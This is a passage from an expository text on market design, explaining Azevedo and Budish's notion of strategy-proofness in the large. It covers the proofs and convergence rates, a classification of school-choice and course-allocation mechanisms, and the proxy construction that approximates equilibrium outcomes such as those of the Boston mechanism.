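The calculation is simplest with two equally likely types, x and y. The number of x reports among N other agents is then distributed like the number of heads in N tosses of a fair coin. An agent who reports x instead of y adds one to the total, which shifts the distribution one step to the right. The probability of each total therefore changes by the difference between two neighbouring binomial probabilities. Because these probabilities rise to a peak and then fall, the sizes of the changes add up to the height of the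 peak on each side, or exactly twice the largest binomial probability. With 100 other agents, this total change is 2 × 0.080, or about 0.16, and with 10,000 it is about 0.016. The peak is close to √(2/(πN)), so a hundred times as many agents make the total change ten times smaller.

An agent can gain at most half of this amount through influence. The increases and decreases in probability cancel out, so the agent does best when every distribution that becomes more likely gives utility 1 and every other gives 0. One perverse voting rule reaches this maximum. Suppose a town chooses between a park and a road by building whichever gets fewer votes, and 100 other voters each vote by tossing a fair coin. Like every voting rule, this one is envy-free. But a voter who wants the park can raise its chances by 0.08 by voting for the road, since that vote decides the outcome when the others split 50–50.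 With 10,000 other voters, the gain is 0.008. So without further assumptions about the mechanism, no general bound for EF mechanisms can shrink faster than 1/√n.

For more than two types, Azevedo and Budish compare the probability of each d under the two reports. The multinomial formula gives

Pr(d | t′) / Pr(d | t) = [d(t′)/m(t′)] / [d(t)/m(t)],

where d(t) is the share of agents who report t in d, and m(t) is the share expected under m. If both shares are close to what m predicts, the ratio is close to 1, and switching reports hardly changes the probability of d. If they are far from it, d is unlikely under either report, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws can stray from its mean, limits the total probability of all such cases. The proof has to choose how close counts as close. A narrow margin keeps the ratios near 1 but leaves more cases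 outside it. A margin slightly wider than 1/√n makes both errors small, and the extra width is the source of the ε in the exponent. The two-type calculation needs no such correction.

The number of types affects the constant. A lie moves one agent from the count of t to the count of t′ and changes no other count, so only random variation in these two counts can mask it. With ten equally likely types, about 20 of 100 other agents report t or t′, and the total change in probabilities is about 0.35 instead of 0.16. With 10,000 other agents, it is about 0.036. Just five schools allow 120 strict rankings, so the constant can be large in realistic markets. It also grows without limit as a type becomes rarer.

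Under many mechanisms, influence shrinks faster than Lemma A.1 implies. In the table for PS, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, because one agent among n changes the run-out times by order 1/n and the lotteries vary smoothly with those times. Echenique and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for their mechanism when each agent receives one object, provided the shares of types and objects exactly match those in the limiting economy the designer specified. If they don't match, the bound also includes a term proportional to the mismatch. *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (2019) gives a bound of order 1/n for competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, a relative of HZ in which agents with equal budgets buy shares of items. Azevedo and Budish's lemma is weaker but doesn't require smoothness. Under the perverse voting rule, one vote either changes nothing or changes the outcome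 completely, and the lemma still applies because it depends only on how likely each distribution of reports is.

### Envy that comes from the lottery

In an EF-TB mechanism, the envy term can be positive. Take RSD with three agents and one copy each of a, b and c. Agent 1 ranks them a, b, c, with utilities 1, 0.9 and 0. Agent 2 ranks them a, c, b, and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. Across the six orders, agent 1 has a 1/2 chance of a and a 1/6 chance of b, for an expected utility of 0.65. Agent 3 gets b in every order except the one where agent 2 picks first and agent 1 second. Agent 1 values agent 3's lottery at 0.75, and so envies agent 3 by 0.10 before the draw.

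Now suppose the market contains thousands of copies of each agent and each object. At first, two-thirds of the agents take a when their turn comes, so a lasts for about the first half of the order. The first and third kinds of agent then both take b, which lasts until about three-quarters of the way through. An agent of the first kind gets a with probability close to 1/2 and b with probability close to 1/4, for an expected utility of about 0.725. An agent of the third kind gets b with probability close to 3/4, which the first kind values at only about 0.675, so the first kind no longer envies the third.

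Envy after the draw does not shrink as the market grows. An agent of the first kind who just misses b gets nothing of value and envies, by 0.9, an agent of the third kind who was a few places earlier. But the average envy of one type towards another does shrink. By anonymity, this average, taken over all possible draws, equals the envy between two individual agents before the draw, which is the quantity in the first sum.

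Lemma A.2 bounds this average. Take two types, t and t′, and divide the lottery numbers from 0 to 1 into K equal intervals. A type-t′ agent in one interval cannot get anything that type t prefers to the worst outcome of a type-t agent in the next better interval, because every type-t agent there has a better number. Type t's average envy within an interval is therefore at most the difference in utility between its worst outcomes in that interval and the next better one. These differences add up to at most 1, because utility ranges from 0 to 1, so average envy would be at most 1/K if each interval held exactly 1/K of each group. Azevedo and Budish allow each group's share in an interval to differ from 1/K by up to 1/K², which adds at most 2/K and brings the bound on average envy to 3/K.

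The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the chance that random numbers are unevenly spread, to determine how large K can be. For I independent draws from 0 to 1, the probability that there is some point where the share of draws below it differs from the expected share by more than δ is at most 2·exp(−2Iδ²). To keep every interval within 1/K² of its expected share, the proof sets δ = 1/(2K²), which makes the exponent −I/(2K⁴). The number of agents of each type, I, therefore has to grow slightly faster than K⁴. This means K can grow only about as fast as the fourth root of I, and the bound of 3/K shrinks at the same rate, which gives the theorem its exponent of −1/4. Applying Hoeffding's inequality again shows that, for any full-support m, every type almost certainly has at least half its expected number of agents, so I grows in proportion to n.

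The fourth root comes from using the intervals, and an argument that Azevedo and Budish do not use gives a faster rate. Let V(x) be the lowest utility that any type-t agent with a lottery number of at least x receives, or 1 if there is no such agent. EF-TB implies that a type-t agent with number x gets exactly V(x), while a type-t′ agent with number x gets an outcome that type t values at no more than V(x). Type t's average envy of type t′ is therefore at most the average of V over the t′ group's lottery numbers minus its average over the t group's. Since V never falls as x rises and stays between 0 and 1, this difference cannot exceed the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions of lottery numbers. By the same Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the expected gap is at most about 2.5/√I, where I is the size of the smaller group. Envy before the draw therefore shrinks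 at least as fast as 1/√n, matching the rate for EF mechanisms.

### Priority groups and other extensions

The proof uses very little information about the mechanism. Lemma A.1 is a fact about random draws that holds for any mechanism, and Azevedo and Budish note that it applies unchanged to school choice with priority groups. Lemma A.2 also applies there as long as t and t′ belong to the same group, and the extended definition of SP-L considers only misreports within a group.

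Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier (2022), in *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies*, apply the same idea to markets where buyers with budgets compete for items such as advertising slots and the designer taxes or subsidises some purchases to meet fairness targets. These interventions can make buyers in one group envy those in another. The mechanism is still SP-L, with the same bound of C·n^(−1/2+ε), as long as no buyer envies another in the same group and the group facing the intervention grows with the market.

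The theorem often lets a designer prove in a few lines that a new mechanism is SP-L. Nguyen and colleagues give every agent the same distribution of random budgets and let all of them buy at the same prices. No agent can then envy another's lottery, so the mechanism is SP-L by the theorem, even though agents receive bundles of objects.

### What the rates mean

If we set C = 1 and ignore ε, the EF bound is 1/√n, which falls to 0.01 with 10,000 agents. The EF-TB bound is the fourth root of 1/n, which reaches 0.01 only with 100 million agents, far more than any school district has. Halving the bound takes four times as many agents for EF and sixteen times as many for EF-TB.

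These figures illustrate the exponents and do not say how large a market has to be, because the theorem leaves C unspecified. For one part of the proof, it is possible to see how large the constants are. The explicit bound on envy before the draw is

3/K + 12K·exp(−I/(2K⁴))

for any whole number K, where I is again the size of the smaller group. Even with the best choice of K, this falls below 1, the largest envy possible, only when I reaches about 2,700. It falls below 0.1 at about 22 million and below 0.01 at about 290 billion. The shortcut through V(x) needs about 63,000 agents of each type to bring the same quantity below 0.01.

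Both rates are upper bounds on the gain from lying, and the true gain can be much smaller. For example, RSD is exactly strategy-proof, so no agent can gain by lying in a market of any size, yet the theorem gives it the slower of the two rates. In the three-agent market, agent 1 envies agent 3 by 0.10 but does not get agent 3's lottery by copying agent 3's ranking. Two agents now rank b first, and agent 1 gets b with probability 1/2 and a with probability 1/6, for an expected utility of 0.617. Influence has lowered the value of the copied lottery by 0.133, more than the 0.10 of envy, so agent 1 loses 0.033 by lying. Azevedo and Budish's proof bounds envy and influence separately, so its bound does not account for negative influence that cancels positive envy.

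Azevedo and Budish call their convergence rates reasonable but concede that the rates rarely settle whether a particular market, such as one with 1,000 participants, is large. Even for a specific mechanism, they write, "convergence is often slow or includes a large constant term". The exception they give is the double auction, in which buyers and sellers both submit bids. Aldo Rustichini, Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams showed that, with uniformly distributed values, a double auction with six buyers and sellers comes within one per cent of full efficiency. For most other mechanisms, Azevedo and Budish recommend using data or simulations from the market in question to support the claim that it is large.

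## Which assignment mechanisms pass and which fail

To show that a mechanism is manipulable in the large, it is enough to find one full-support distribution of reports under which some payoff type gains from lying and the gain does not vanish as the market grows. Showing that a mechanism passes means ruling out such gains for every full-support distribution, which Theorem 1 usually does. Azevedo and Budish used these two methods to classify the best-known mechanisms that are not strategy-proof. The table gives their results for assignment without money, and also covers RSD and two newer mechanisms for bundles that Nguyen and colleagues discuss.

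| Each agent gets | Mechanism | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | RSD | Passes | Strategy-proof in every market |
| One object | PS | Passes | Envy-free |
| One object | HZ | Passes | Envy-free |
| One object | Boston | Fails | Ranking a popular school first costs the student their chance at the next one |
| One object | Adaptive Boston | Fails | The same, when both schools fill in the first round |
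| A bundle | Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes | Passes | Envy-free but for tie-breaking |
| A bundle | Generalised HZ | Passes | Envy-free |
| A bundle | Bundled probabilistic serial | Passes | Envy-free |
| A bundle | CERI-S | Passes | Envy-free |
| A bundle | Harvard Business School draft | Fails | An early turn is wasted on a course that would have lasted |
| A bundle | Bidding points auction | Fails | Points bid on a lost course buy nothing |

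### One object each

HZ passes because agents with equal budgets never envy each other at any market-clearing prices. Several sets of prices can clear the same market, and Azevedo and Budish let the mechanism pick any of them, provided the choice depends only on how many agents made each report. A single lie could therefore move the market to a quite different equilibrium, but the theorem does not require prices to change smoothly with reports.

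The Boston mechanism fails in the earlier two-school market, where a student's limiting chance of getting a school by ranking it first is 1/4 for A and 1/2 for B. A student who values A at 1 and B at v gains by ranking B first whenever v exceeds 1/2.

In a very small market, B occasionally has a seat left for the second round, which gives the truthful student another chance at a seat and raises the threshold slightly.

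| Students | Seats at each school | Lying pays if v exceeds | Gain from lying if v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.098 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.132 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| Limit | | 0.50 | 0.150 |

The gain from lying grows as the market gets larger, whereas SP-L requires it to shrink toward zero. A family can find the profitable lie with only a rough idea of how popular the two schools are.

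Under the ordinary Boston mechanism, a student who misses their first choice may spend the second round applying to a school that is already full, while others take the seats at their third choice. The adaptive Boston mechanism lets the student skip full schools. This removes one reason not to rank a popular school second, but ranking one first is still a gamble. With only two schools, there is never another school to skip to, so the two mechanisms give identical lotteries at every market size, and the counterexample to the ordinary mechanism also applies to the adaptive one. Both therefore fail SP-L, although they can be compared using Mennle and Seuken's degree of strategyproofness.

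### Bundles of courses

When business schools assign each student a whole schedule of courses, exact strategy-proofness has even greater drawbacks than in school choice. Azevedo and Budish note that the only strategy-proof and ex post efficient mechanisms for this problem are dictatorships, in which students take turns choosing complete schedules. The first students take the most popular courses, leaving the last with whatever remains.

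Harvard Business School used a draft to assign courses. Students rank individual courses, and a lottery puts the students in order. In each round, the mechanism gives each student in turn their highest-ranked course that still has room, and the order reverses after every round. The draft is manipulable in the large, although it looks like a fairer relative of RSD.

Azevedo and Budish show that a student can gain by misreporting preferences in the draft, using an example adapted from Eric Budish and Estelle Cantillon's study of it. Four courses, A, B, C and D, each have room for two-thirds of the students, and every student takes two courses. One-third of the students report the order A, B, C, D, another third report B, A, C, D, and the rest report A, C, D, B. In the first round, two-thirds of the students take A, which fills or nearly fills it. Only one-third take B, so B lasts until about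 the end of the second round. A student who truly ranks the courses B, A, C, D gets B in the first round, but A is then gone, so the student gets C in the second. By reporting A, B, C, D instead, the same student gets A in the first round and B in the second.

That distribution has only three kinds of report, but SP-L applies only to distributions with full support. The example still works if 94% of the students are split equally between the three orders and the other 6% are spread evenly over all 24 possible orders. Course A then has a few seats left after the first round, enough for about the first 8% of those who want it in the second. A truthful student with the order B, A, C, D therefore gets A and B about 8% of the time and B and C otherwise. A student with the same preferences who misreports still gets A and B with probability close to 1.

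Unlike the lie in the Boston example, this one helps every student with that ranking, however strongly they prefer one course to another, provided that swapping a course for a better one always improves a schedule. The draft also violates the condition in Theorem 1, because a student who ranks the courses B, A, C, D and has a very good lottery number can finish with B and C and envy someone with a worse number who holds A and B.

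The bidding points auction, which several business schools have used, fails for a different reason. Each student divides a fixed number of points among the courses, and the mechanism accepts bids from the highest down until courses fill. Suppose a student has 900 points and likes three courses equally, and the lowest winning bid for each is 600. Truthful bids of 300 on each course win nothing, while bidding all 900 points on one course wins it. Students use the same points to describe their preferences and to buy courses, and the mechanism never moves points from a course the student has lost to one the student could still win.

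Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (A-CEEI), which Budish proposed in 2011, separates those two roles. Students report preferences over schedules, and the mechanism sets a price for each course and buys each student the best schedule they can afford. With the budget from the previous example, and its cutoffs as prices, it would buy the truthful student one of the three courses. If budgets were exactly equal, either both or neither of two students who want the last seat in a course could afford it. So each student gets a lottery number l between 0 and 1 and a budget of 1 + βl, where β is small. A student with a larger budget could have bought anything that a student with a smaller one bought, so students can envy only those with better lottery numbers, and Theorem 1 applies. Nguyen and colleagues point out that A-CEEI reduces to RSD if every student wants only one course.

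The other bundle mechanisms in the table avoid envy even before the draw, so they get the theorem's faster rate. Generalised HZ lets students with equal budgets buy probability shares of several courses. In bundled probabilistic serial, students eat shares of their favourite available bundle instead of their favourite object.

CERI-S, from Nguyen and colleagues' 2025 paper, draws every student's budget from the same distribution and uses a single set of prices. A-CEEI finds new prices for each draw of the budgets, so students can envy each other's lotteries before the draw. CERI-S first sets prices so that expected demand fits capacity, then draws the budgets jointly. For example, suppose two students both prefer course a to course b, each course has one seat, and each student has a budget of 1 or 2 with equal probability. At prices of 2 for a and 1 for b, each student gets each course half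 the time. If the mechanism always gives one student a budget of 1 when the other has 2, each course gets exactly one student.

An exact fit is not always possible with larger schedules. Nguyen and colleagues prove that no course need exceed its capacity by more than Δ − 1 seats, where Δ is the number of courses in the largest schedule. For five-course schedules, that is at most four extra seats, however many students there are. If the possible budgets are also close enough together, a student who envies another after the draw would no longer do so if one course were removed from the other student's schedule, a guarantee that bundled probabilistic serial lacks.

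### A test case: minimising the average rank

School districts often judge an assignment by how many students got their first choice, their second, and so on. A rank-minimising mechanism counts 1 for each first choice, 2 for each second, and so on, then picks an assignment with the lowest total, breaking ties at random. Clayton Featherstone, who brought the idea into economics, found that Teach For America uses the distribution of ranks in this way to place teachers. Ortega and Klein (2022), in *The Cost of Strategy-Proofness in School Choice*, applied the mechanism to the reported preferences of 10,131 students in Budapest. Among students who got a place, the average rank was 1.48, compared with 2.1 under deferred acceptance, the strategy-proof mechanism that Hungary uses.

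Azevedo and Budish did not classify rank-minimising mechanisms, so these make a useful test of their classification. Featherstone proved that no rank-minimising mechanism is strategy-proof. Theorem 1 cannot show that they are strategy-proof in the large, because it relies on envy-freeness, and Okumura (2024) reports in *Strategic Analysis of Fair Rank-Minimizing Mechanisms with Agent Refusal Option* that minimising ranks is incompatible with even a weak form of it. But the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, and envy in finite markets might still fade as they grow.

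A mechanism that minimizes the sum of the ranks students give their assigned schools is not strategy-proof in the large, as a market with three schools shows. Suppose there are 600 students, with 100 seats at A, 100 at B and 400 at C. On average, 200 students report the order A, B, C, another 200 report B, A, C, and 50 report each of the other four orders. If everyone starts at C, moving a student who reported A, B, C into A lowers the sum by two, while moving a student who reported A, C, B lowers it by only one. The mechanism therefore gives every seat at A to students who reported A, B, C, and about half of them get one. A student whose true order is A, C, B gets C for certain by reporting it. Reporting A, B, C instead gives that student A with probability 1/2 and C otherwise, which is better under any utilities. The gain from misreporting stays the same if all the numbers grow in proportion.

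There are more favourable results for students with special beliefs. Featherstone showed that reporting truthfully is a best response for students who know almost nothing about the others' preferences or the schools' capacities. Afshin Nikzad showed that it is optimal in expectation when every ranking is equally likely. In those settings a student has no reason to think one school is easier to get into than another. The lie in the example depends on knowing that C is large and unpopular, and SP-L also covers students who know that.

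Troyan (2022), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism*, defends the mechanism by a different standard. A lie is obvious if its worst possible outcome is better than the truth's worst, or its best possible outcome is better than the truth's best. Troyan proves that the rank-minimising mechanism has no obvious lies, whereas the Boston mechanism does. In the three-school market, the truth and the lie have the same best outcome, A, and the same worst outcome, B, so the lie is not obvious. Either report can lead to B, the student's least favourite, if all the other students submit the same ranking as this student.

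Unlike SP-L, Troyan's test needs no assumption about beliefs, which is an advantage. But it ignores how likely each outcome is, and the lie in the example changes only those likelihoods. A parent who has heard that C always has room to spare could find the lie fairly easily.

Whether students would actually lie is unsettled. Ortega and Klein doubt it, because the average student could gain less than one rank by lying in random markets and less than two in the Budapest data, and a misjudged lie can leave the student worse off. They also had between 20% and 80% of the students who could gain by lying do so, and the distribution of ranks barely changed. The three-school example is consistent with their figures, since the lie there gains half a rank on average. But half a rank can be a large gain in utility if the student values A much more than C.

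*Strategic manipulation of preferences in the rank minimization mechanism* (2024) finds that the mechanism's assignments are sensitive to strategic reports. According to Okumura, it used simulations and Amsterdam's real matching market to show that such reports can make the overall assignment worse.

Okumura considers a case outside the usual model, in which students can refuse the seat they are assigned. They can then safely rank their outside option last. The mechanism counts leaving them unassigned as a very bad outcome, so it is more likely to give them a seat. When ties are broken uniformly, students who misreport in certain ways of this kind never do worse than by telling the truth, whatever the others report, and sometimes do better. Such misreports can also leave good seats empty.

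### The size of the gain, who gets it and in what market

A mechanism may fail even though no one in a given city has a reason to lie. If half of the students prefer each school in the two-school market, the chance of admission is 1/3 at both, and no one gains by lying under the Boston mechanism. Conversely, students can still gain by lying under a mechanism that passes, in the markets where schools use it.

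*Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of mechanism on student preferences from three business schools. For each student, a computer search raised or lowered the stated value of one course at a time and kept any change that helped. The table shows the results when the other students are random draws from the school's population, which is close to the interim view in SP-L. The gains are averages over only the students for whom the search found a lie that helped.

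| School | Students | Draft: number who gain, average gain | A-CEEI: number who gain, average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small business school | About 150 | 63, 9.0% | 0 |
| Ivy League business school | About 500 | 117, 20.7% | 11, 4.7% |
| Another business school | About 500 | 64, 21.6% | 0 |

The two mechanisms differ in the direction the classification predicts, but the search found no profitable lie for most students under the draft and found some under A-CEEI. The search covered only simple lies and assumed that reported preferences were students' true preferences. It first tested each change with as few as five random draws, then tested the promising ones more thoroughly. Two of the researchers are founding directors of the company that sells the A-CEEI software.

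The 11 students at the Ivy League school matter because the version of A-CEEI in the table is envy-free but for tie-breaking. Its algorithm adjusts budgets slightly after students report their preferences, so that the market clears, but it must not leave a student envying anyone with a worse lottery number. Suppose that Alice and Bob both want the last seat in a popular course. Alice likes supervised research even more, and it has unlimited places, so she gets one whether she ranks it above or below the course. If she ranks research first, she does not envy Bob when he gets the seat, so the algorithm can favour him. If she ranks it below the course, she would count as envying him, so the algorithm cannot favour him when her lottery number is better.

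Budish and colleagues closed this gap by comparing Alice's schedule with Bob's plus any courses that are free to everyone. After that change, the search found no profitable lies at any of the three schools against randomly drawn classmates. Both versions pass SP-L, so a school could not have used that test alone to choose between them.

For course allocation, the guarantee in Theorem 1 is informative only when students far outnumber payoff types, where a type is a ranking of all possible schedules. Fifty courses allow about 2.1 million five-course schedules, and the number of ways to rank them exceeds any conceivable enrolment. Budish and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantee is barely informative for real schools, so they turned to experiments.

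These results also apply to mechanisms as defined, and software can depart from the definition. The earlier commercial version of A-CEEI often failed to clear the market exactly, so it ended by giving students extra budget, one at a time, to spend on courses with empty seats. Budish and colleagues note that this last step is not known to be SP-L. Their new algorithm cleared every market they tried, so it did not need the step.

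## What the condition costs compared with equilibrium design

In a large market, some SP-L mechanism comes close to any given equilibrium outcome, provided that the outcome does not jump when beliefs change slightly (Azevedo and Budish, Theorem 2). This largely answers the objection that SP-L rules out mechanisms a designer might want to keep, such as the Boston mechanism. Under that mechanism, families who anticipate one another's strategies may settle into an equilibrium, and its outcome could be better than anything a truthful mechanism delivers. The objection is still serious for exact strategy-proofness, because Zhou's theorem shows that an SP mechanism cannot be both symmetric and ex ante efficient.

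### What the theorem states

The theorem is about outcome rules, which Azevedo and Budish call social choice functions. For every market size, an outcome rule gives each agent a lottery that depends on everyone's payoff types and on a belief μ that all agents share. The belief is a full-support distribution from which agents think one another's types are independently drawn. The rule has to depend on beliefs because they affect what people do. Under the Boston mechanism, for example, a student who expects many rivals for a popular school may not risk ranking it first.

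The outcome rule must meet two conditions. First, limit Bayes–Nash equilibria must implement it. This means that some mechanism, with a strategy for each payoff type and belief, produces the rule's outcomes, and that for any given ε > 0, no agent in a large enough market can expect to gain more than ε by deviating from the strategy.

The second condition is continuity. In a large market where the agents' payoff types are fixed and their actual distribution is close to μ, a small change in the shared belief must change the outcomes only slightly.

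If both conditions hold, there is an SP-L mechanism that approximates the rule. For each full-support μ, the lottery a truthful agent of any type expects from this mechanism converges to the lottery the rule would give that type as the market grows. Unlike Theorem 1, this theorem gives no rate of convergence.

### Playing the equilibrium on everyone's behalf

The proof builds the SP-L mechanism out of the original one. Agents report their payoff types, and the new mechanism calculates m̂, the share of agents who reported each type. For an agent who reports t, it then plays the strategy that type t would use in the original mechanism's equilibrium if everyone believed types were distributed according to m̂. The original mechanism turns the resulting actions into an assignment.

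If everyone is truthful, the law of large numbers implies that m̂ is close to μ in a large market. Continuity then ensures the outcome is close to the one the agents would have reached by playing the equilibrium themselves.

An agent of type t who reports t′ gets roughly the lottery that type t′ gets in equilibrium. The agent could have obtained that lottery in the original mechanism by acting as type t′ does, but would gain almost nothing by doing so in equilibrium. The false report also changes m̂, but only by one agent's share, so continuity makes the effect negligible.

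If the other agents misreport so that their reports follow some distribution m instead of μ, the mechanism plays the equilibrium for the wrong belief. As Azevedo and Budish explained in 2011, this does not hurt a truthful agent, because the mechanism makes the others act exactly as a population with distribution m would and gives the truthful agent the best response to that population. This argument requires each agent to care only about their own outcome and not about the others' true types. It could fail if, for instance, other families' preferences contained information about how good a school was.

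The construction resembles the revelation principle, which Roger Myerson set out in 1979. In both, agents report their types and the mechanism plays an equilibrium for them. With the revelation principle, however, the designer must know the true distribution μ in advance and fix the strategies for that distribution. Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium, but it may stop being optimal if other agents lie, because the strategies do not adjust to what those agents report.

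### The Boston mechanism by proxy

Azevedo and Budish apply the theorem to a simplified Boston mechanism with one round. Each student applies to one school. If a school has more applicants than seats, a lottery decides who gets in, and the losers get no seat. As before, the chance of admission in a large market is the school's number of seats divided by its number of applicants, capped at 1.

Take the earlier two-school market, with 900 students and 150 seats at each school. Suppose that 600 students prefer A and value B at 0.8 times as much, while the other 300 prefer B. If everyone points to their favourite, students who prefer A do better by switching to B. As they switch, the chance at B falls and the chance at A rises, until they no longer care which school they point to. If x is the share of all students pointing to A, this happens when

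(1/6)/x = 0.8 × (1/6)/(1 − x),

which gives x = 5/9. In equilibrium, 500 students point to A and 400 to B, including 100 who prefer A. The chance of admission is 0.30 at A and 0.375 at B.

With the proxy, families do not have to work this out. They report their utilities, and the mechanism calculates the two admission chances. It chooses B for students who prefer B. For each student who prefers A, it chooses A with probability 5/6 and B otherwise. A student who prefers A expects 0.30 from telling the truth and the same from claiming to prefer B (0.8 × 0.375 = 0.30).

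The difference from a revelation mechanism appears when the other students' reports are not what the designer expected. The table shows a large market where the designer of the revelation mechanism assumed that two-thirds of students prefer A.

| Share reporting that they prefer A | Mechanism | Chance at A | Chance at B | Student who prefers A: truth | Same student: lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
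| 2/3 | Either | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 9/10 | Revelation | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 9/10 | Proxy | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the second row, the revelation mechanism still sends five-sixths of the students who report A to A, which leaves B with few applicants. A student who prefers A can then nearly double their expected utility by lying. The proxy removes this opportunity by sending more of the other students to B.

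Azevedo and Budish note that the result closely resembles HZ, which computes prices, whereas the proxy computes admission chances. In this market the two coincide. With budgets of 1, prices of 10/3 for A and 8/3 for B clear the market, and a student can buy a 0.30 chance of A or a 0.375 chance of B. The two can differ if a school has spare seats, because HZ lets a student combine a chance at a popular school with a guaranteed place at an unpopular one, while in the one-round mechanism a student who misses the popular school gets nothing.

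The theorem applies here because the equilibrium admission chances vary continuously with the distribution of types. Azevedo and Budish proved this in their 2016 working paper. They also proved that these chances are unique, although there may be several equilibria that differ in who points where. In the two-school market, as the share of students who prefer A rises from 1/2 to 5/9, the chance at A falls smoothly from 1/3 to 0.30. As the share rises further, the chance stays at 0.30 because more of the students who prefer A switch to B. Azevedo and Budish left the extension to the standard, multi-round Boston mechanism for future research.

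### When outcomes jump

Continuity is a substantial restriction, and some well-known mechanisms violate it. In a bond auction where all winners pay the market-clearing price, a tiny fall in demand can lower the price by a whole step. The 2016 working paper therefore proves a weaker result under quasi-continuity, which allows outcomes to jump, but only at the boundaries between a finite number of regions around any distribution μ. Outcomes must vary continuously within each region, and the realised distribution of types must have a vanishing probability of falling on or very near a boundary.

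If outcomes are continuous at μ, the same conclusion holds. If they jump there, the SP-L mechanism gives agents a mixture of the equilibrium outcomes for distributions very close to μ. In the auction, agents could face the higher price in some draws and the lower price in others.

Azevedo and Budish also give an example where the construction fails altogether. There are two objects, with enough copies for everyone to have their favourite, which is worth 1. Each agent asks for an object and may also send a message that triggers fines of 10. If anyone sends it, everyone who asked for the first object is fined if the number of requests for that object is odd, and everyone who asked for the second is fined if that number is even. In one equilibrium, agents send the message only when their shared belief implies an odd number of requests for the first object. The actual number is random, so each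 group faces about a one-half chance of a fine, and asking for one's favourite is optimal.

The proxy uses the actual reports as the belief, so it triggers fines only when the number is odd. Agents who ask for the first object therefore pay about half the time, and the others never pay. An agent who prefers the first object expects −4 from reporting truthfully and 0 from lying, so the new mechanism is not SP-L.

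No one would design a mechanism like this, and Azevedo and Budish describe their counterexamples as far from market design applications. The example shows only that this construction fails, and another SP-L mechanism might achieve the same outcomes. It is not known exactly when equilibrium design can do better than SP-L in large markets. Azevedo and Budish conclude that a designer may be justified in searching only among SP-L mechanisms, since real participants would struggle to reach an equilibrium whose outcomes are extremely sensitive to beliefs.

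### Is the Boston equilibrium worth copying?

Matching an equilibrium is useful only if the equilibrium outcome is good, and economists disagree about whether it is under the Boston mechanism. In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to replace that mechanism with deferred acceptance. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) set out the empirical case for the change. Under deferred acceptance, students apply to schools in order of preference, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and no acceptance is final until the applications stop. The mechanism is strategy-proof for students. If schools have no priorities and a single lottery breaks all ties, it gives the same result as RSD.

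Some parents opposed the change, and one complained at a public hearing that the new system "takes away the little power that parents have to prioritize". Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2009) gave this complaint a theoretical basis in *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice*. In their example, three students compete for one seat at each of three schools, and all rank the schools in the same order. From the best school to the worst, two students have utilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the third has 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Deferred acceptance gives each student an equal chance at every school, for an expected utility of 1/3. In the Boston equilibrium, the third student ranks the middle school first and gets it, while the other two have equal chances at the best school, so each student's expected utility is 0.4.

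The Boston mechanism collects only rankings, but students reveal how strongly they prefer one school to another through the risks they take in ranking them. An SP-L mechanism has to collect that information directly, because truthful rankings do not contain it. By Theorem 2, a designer who requires SP-L gives up almost nothing in outcomes, but may have to collect students' utilities to achieve this.

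The advantage holds in general if all students rank the schools in the same order and schools have no priorities. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues prove that every student then does at least as well in any symmetric Boston equilibrium as under deferred acceptance, whatever their utilities. A student could draw a type at random from the population distribution and play that type's equilibrium strategy. This would give the student the average chance of getting each school, which is the same lottery as under deferred acceptance. The student's own equilibrium strategy must be at least as good.

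Both assumptions matter. In the two-school market, where rankings differ, a student who prefers A expects 0.30 in the Boston equilibrium but 0.317 under RSD, which gives a 1/4 chance of A and a 1/12 chance of B. Students who prefer B do better under Boston, expecting 0.375 rather than 0.333. *Comparing school choice mechanisms by interim and ex-ante welfare* (Troyan, 2012) keeps the common ranking but adds priorities. In one example, a student with priority at the second-best school values it at 0.85 of the best. Under deferred acceptance, the student can try for the best school without giving up that priority, and expects 0.90. Under the Boston mechanism, trying for the best school risks losing both, so the student chooses the second-best school and gets 0.85 for certain. Troyan shows that the Boston mechanism is again better if welfare is judged before students know their own utilities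 and priorities. A school district might reasonably judge welfare that way, but a family that already has priority at a good school has little reason to.

Students also have to find the Boston equilibrium. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues consider a version of their example with two students of each kind and two seats at each school, where one student of each kind always ranks truthfully. Truthful students with utilities of 0.8 and 0.2 still benefit because a strategic student stops competing for the best school. They expect 0.36, compared with 1/3 under deferred acceptance. The truthful student with utilities of 0.6 and 0.4 expects only 0.32. If both students of that kind played the equilibrium strategy, everyone would expect 0.4. In a large version of the market, the proxy would play this strategy for all such students.

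In *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices*, Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell (2020) estimated the preferences and strategic sophistication of families in Barcelona. They found that replacing the Boston mechanism with deferred acceptance would lower average welfare by €1,020, and that more families would lose than gain. But switching to top trading cycles, a strategy-proof mechanism in which students can in effect trade their priorities, would raise average welfare by €460. Adopting a strategy-proof mechanism in Barcelona therefore need not lower average welfare.

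Azevedo and Budish are cautious about using the proxy in practice. Families may find it hard to understand, and may struggle to state how much better one school is than another. They think clear explanations and a well-tested interface could address both problems, as in Wharton's course allocation. But if the welfare gains are small, they think deferred acceptance is probably better because it is simpler.

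## Approximate and exact truthfulness in large finite markets

SP-L limits how much an agent can gain by lying in a large market, but it does not guarantee that telling the truth is exactly optimal. PS satisfies SP-L, and truth-telling becomes exactly optimal under it for any given agent who is not indifferent between objects, once the market is large enough. But another mechanism that satisfies SP-L gives every such agent a reason to lie in markets of every size.

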